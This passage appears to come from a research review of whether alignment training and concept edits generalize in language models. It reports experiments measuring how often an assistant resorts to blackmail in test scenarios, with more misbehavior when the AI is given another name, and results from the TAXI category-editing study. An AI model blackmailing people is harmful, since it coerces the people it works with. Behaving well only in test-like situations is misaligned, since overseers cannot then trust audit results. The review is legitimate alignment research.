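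Their first attempt used about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant's answers also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger dataset of this kind lowered it to about 1 percent. However, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

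Kutasov and colleagues got better results with a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant never has to resist temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audits. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 percent.

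Training on the test-like scenarios resembles editing the child-specific part, while training on advice resembles editing something more general. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure activations, though, so what changed could again be a character rather than a parent concept. In support of the character explanation, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Blackmail is equally harmful under any name, so at least some of the model's good conduct seems to depend on the character it is playing. They also lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which describe a character more than they teach rules about blackmail.

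Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about Anthropic's alignment training overall. He writes that it often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Even if moral concepts share a component, training may not change it. In the earlier arithmetic, fine-tuning affects the concept of violence only to the extent that activations on the training texts contain the parent. If the training scenarios have a distinctive structure, their activations may have a large component specific to those scenarios, which training can use instead.

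### Changing the category of a concept

Research on editing facts has tested inheritance more directly. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) edits a model to assign something to a new category, then tests whether the properties the model gives it change to match. For example, a model edited to treat a cobra as a kind of dog should also predict that cobras bark. The dataset has 976 such edits, covering animals, plants, foods, drinks, instruments and vehicles.

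Powell and colleagues tried three ways of editing Llama-2 7B: ordinary fine-tuning, ROME (which changes selected weights), and prompting the model to imagine the new category. They gave 19 people the same task. The table shows the proportion of correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Question | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
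| Properties that should change | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Properties that should stay the same | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new category almost perfectly, but its answers about the properties that should change were no better than chance. The other two methods did better but still failed on more than half of those questions. A model can therefore state that a cobra is a dog without inferring that it has a dog's properties. Llama-2 is an old model. Current models would probably follow the prompt more consistently, but that would not show that edits to their weights carry over to related properties equally well.

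TAXI is only loosely comparable to changing a model's values. It moves a child concept to a different parent, as if a developer taught a model that lobbying is a kind of fraud, whereas editing a general harm direction changes the parent and leaves its children in place. TAXI also covers only concrete, everyday categories and tests what a model answers about them, while a change in values should affect what the model does. People largely agree on what follows from an animal being a dog, but not on what follows from classifying lobbying as fraud.

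Property inheritance is a closer parallel because it goes from parent to child, as when a model learns something new about birds and applies it to sparrows. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, found that models are more likely to extend a new property when the two categories are both taxonomically related and highly similar. If harms work the same way, a new lesson about harm in general would carry over to typical kinds, such as violence, more reliably than to unusual ones. Privacy violation would be a good test because it was the category furthest from general harm in Maruyama and Pace's measurements.

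Old categories can also interfere with new ones. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) trained models on one classification of invented entities, then on a conflicting classification with the same names. The models gradually forgot the first classification, but they drew weaker inferences from the second than models that had learned it from scratch. Similarly, if a developer retrained a model to classify a practice as harmful instead of acceptable, the model might label the practice correctly but still sometimes act as if it were acceptable.
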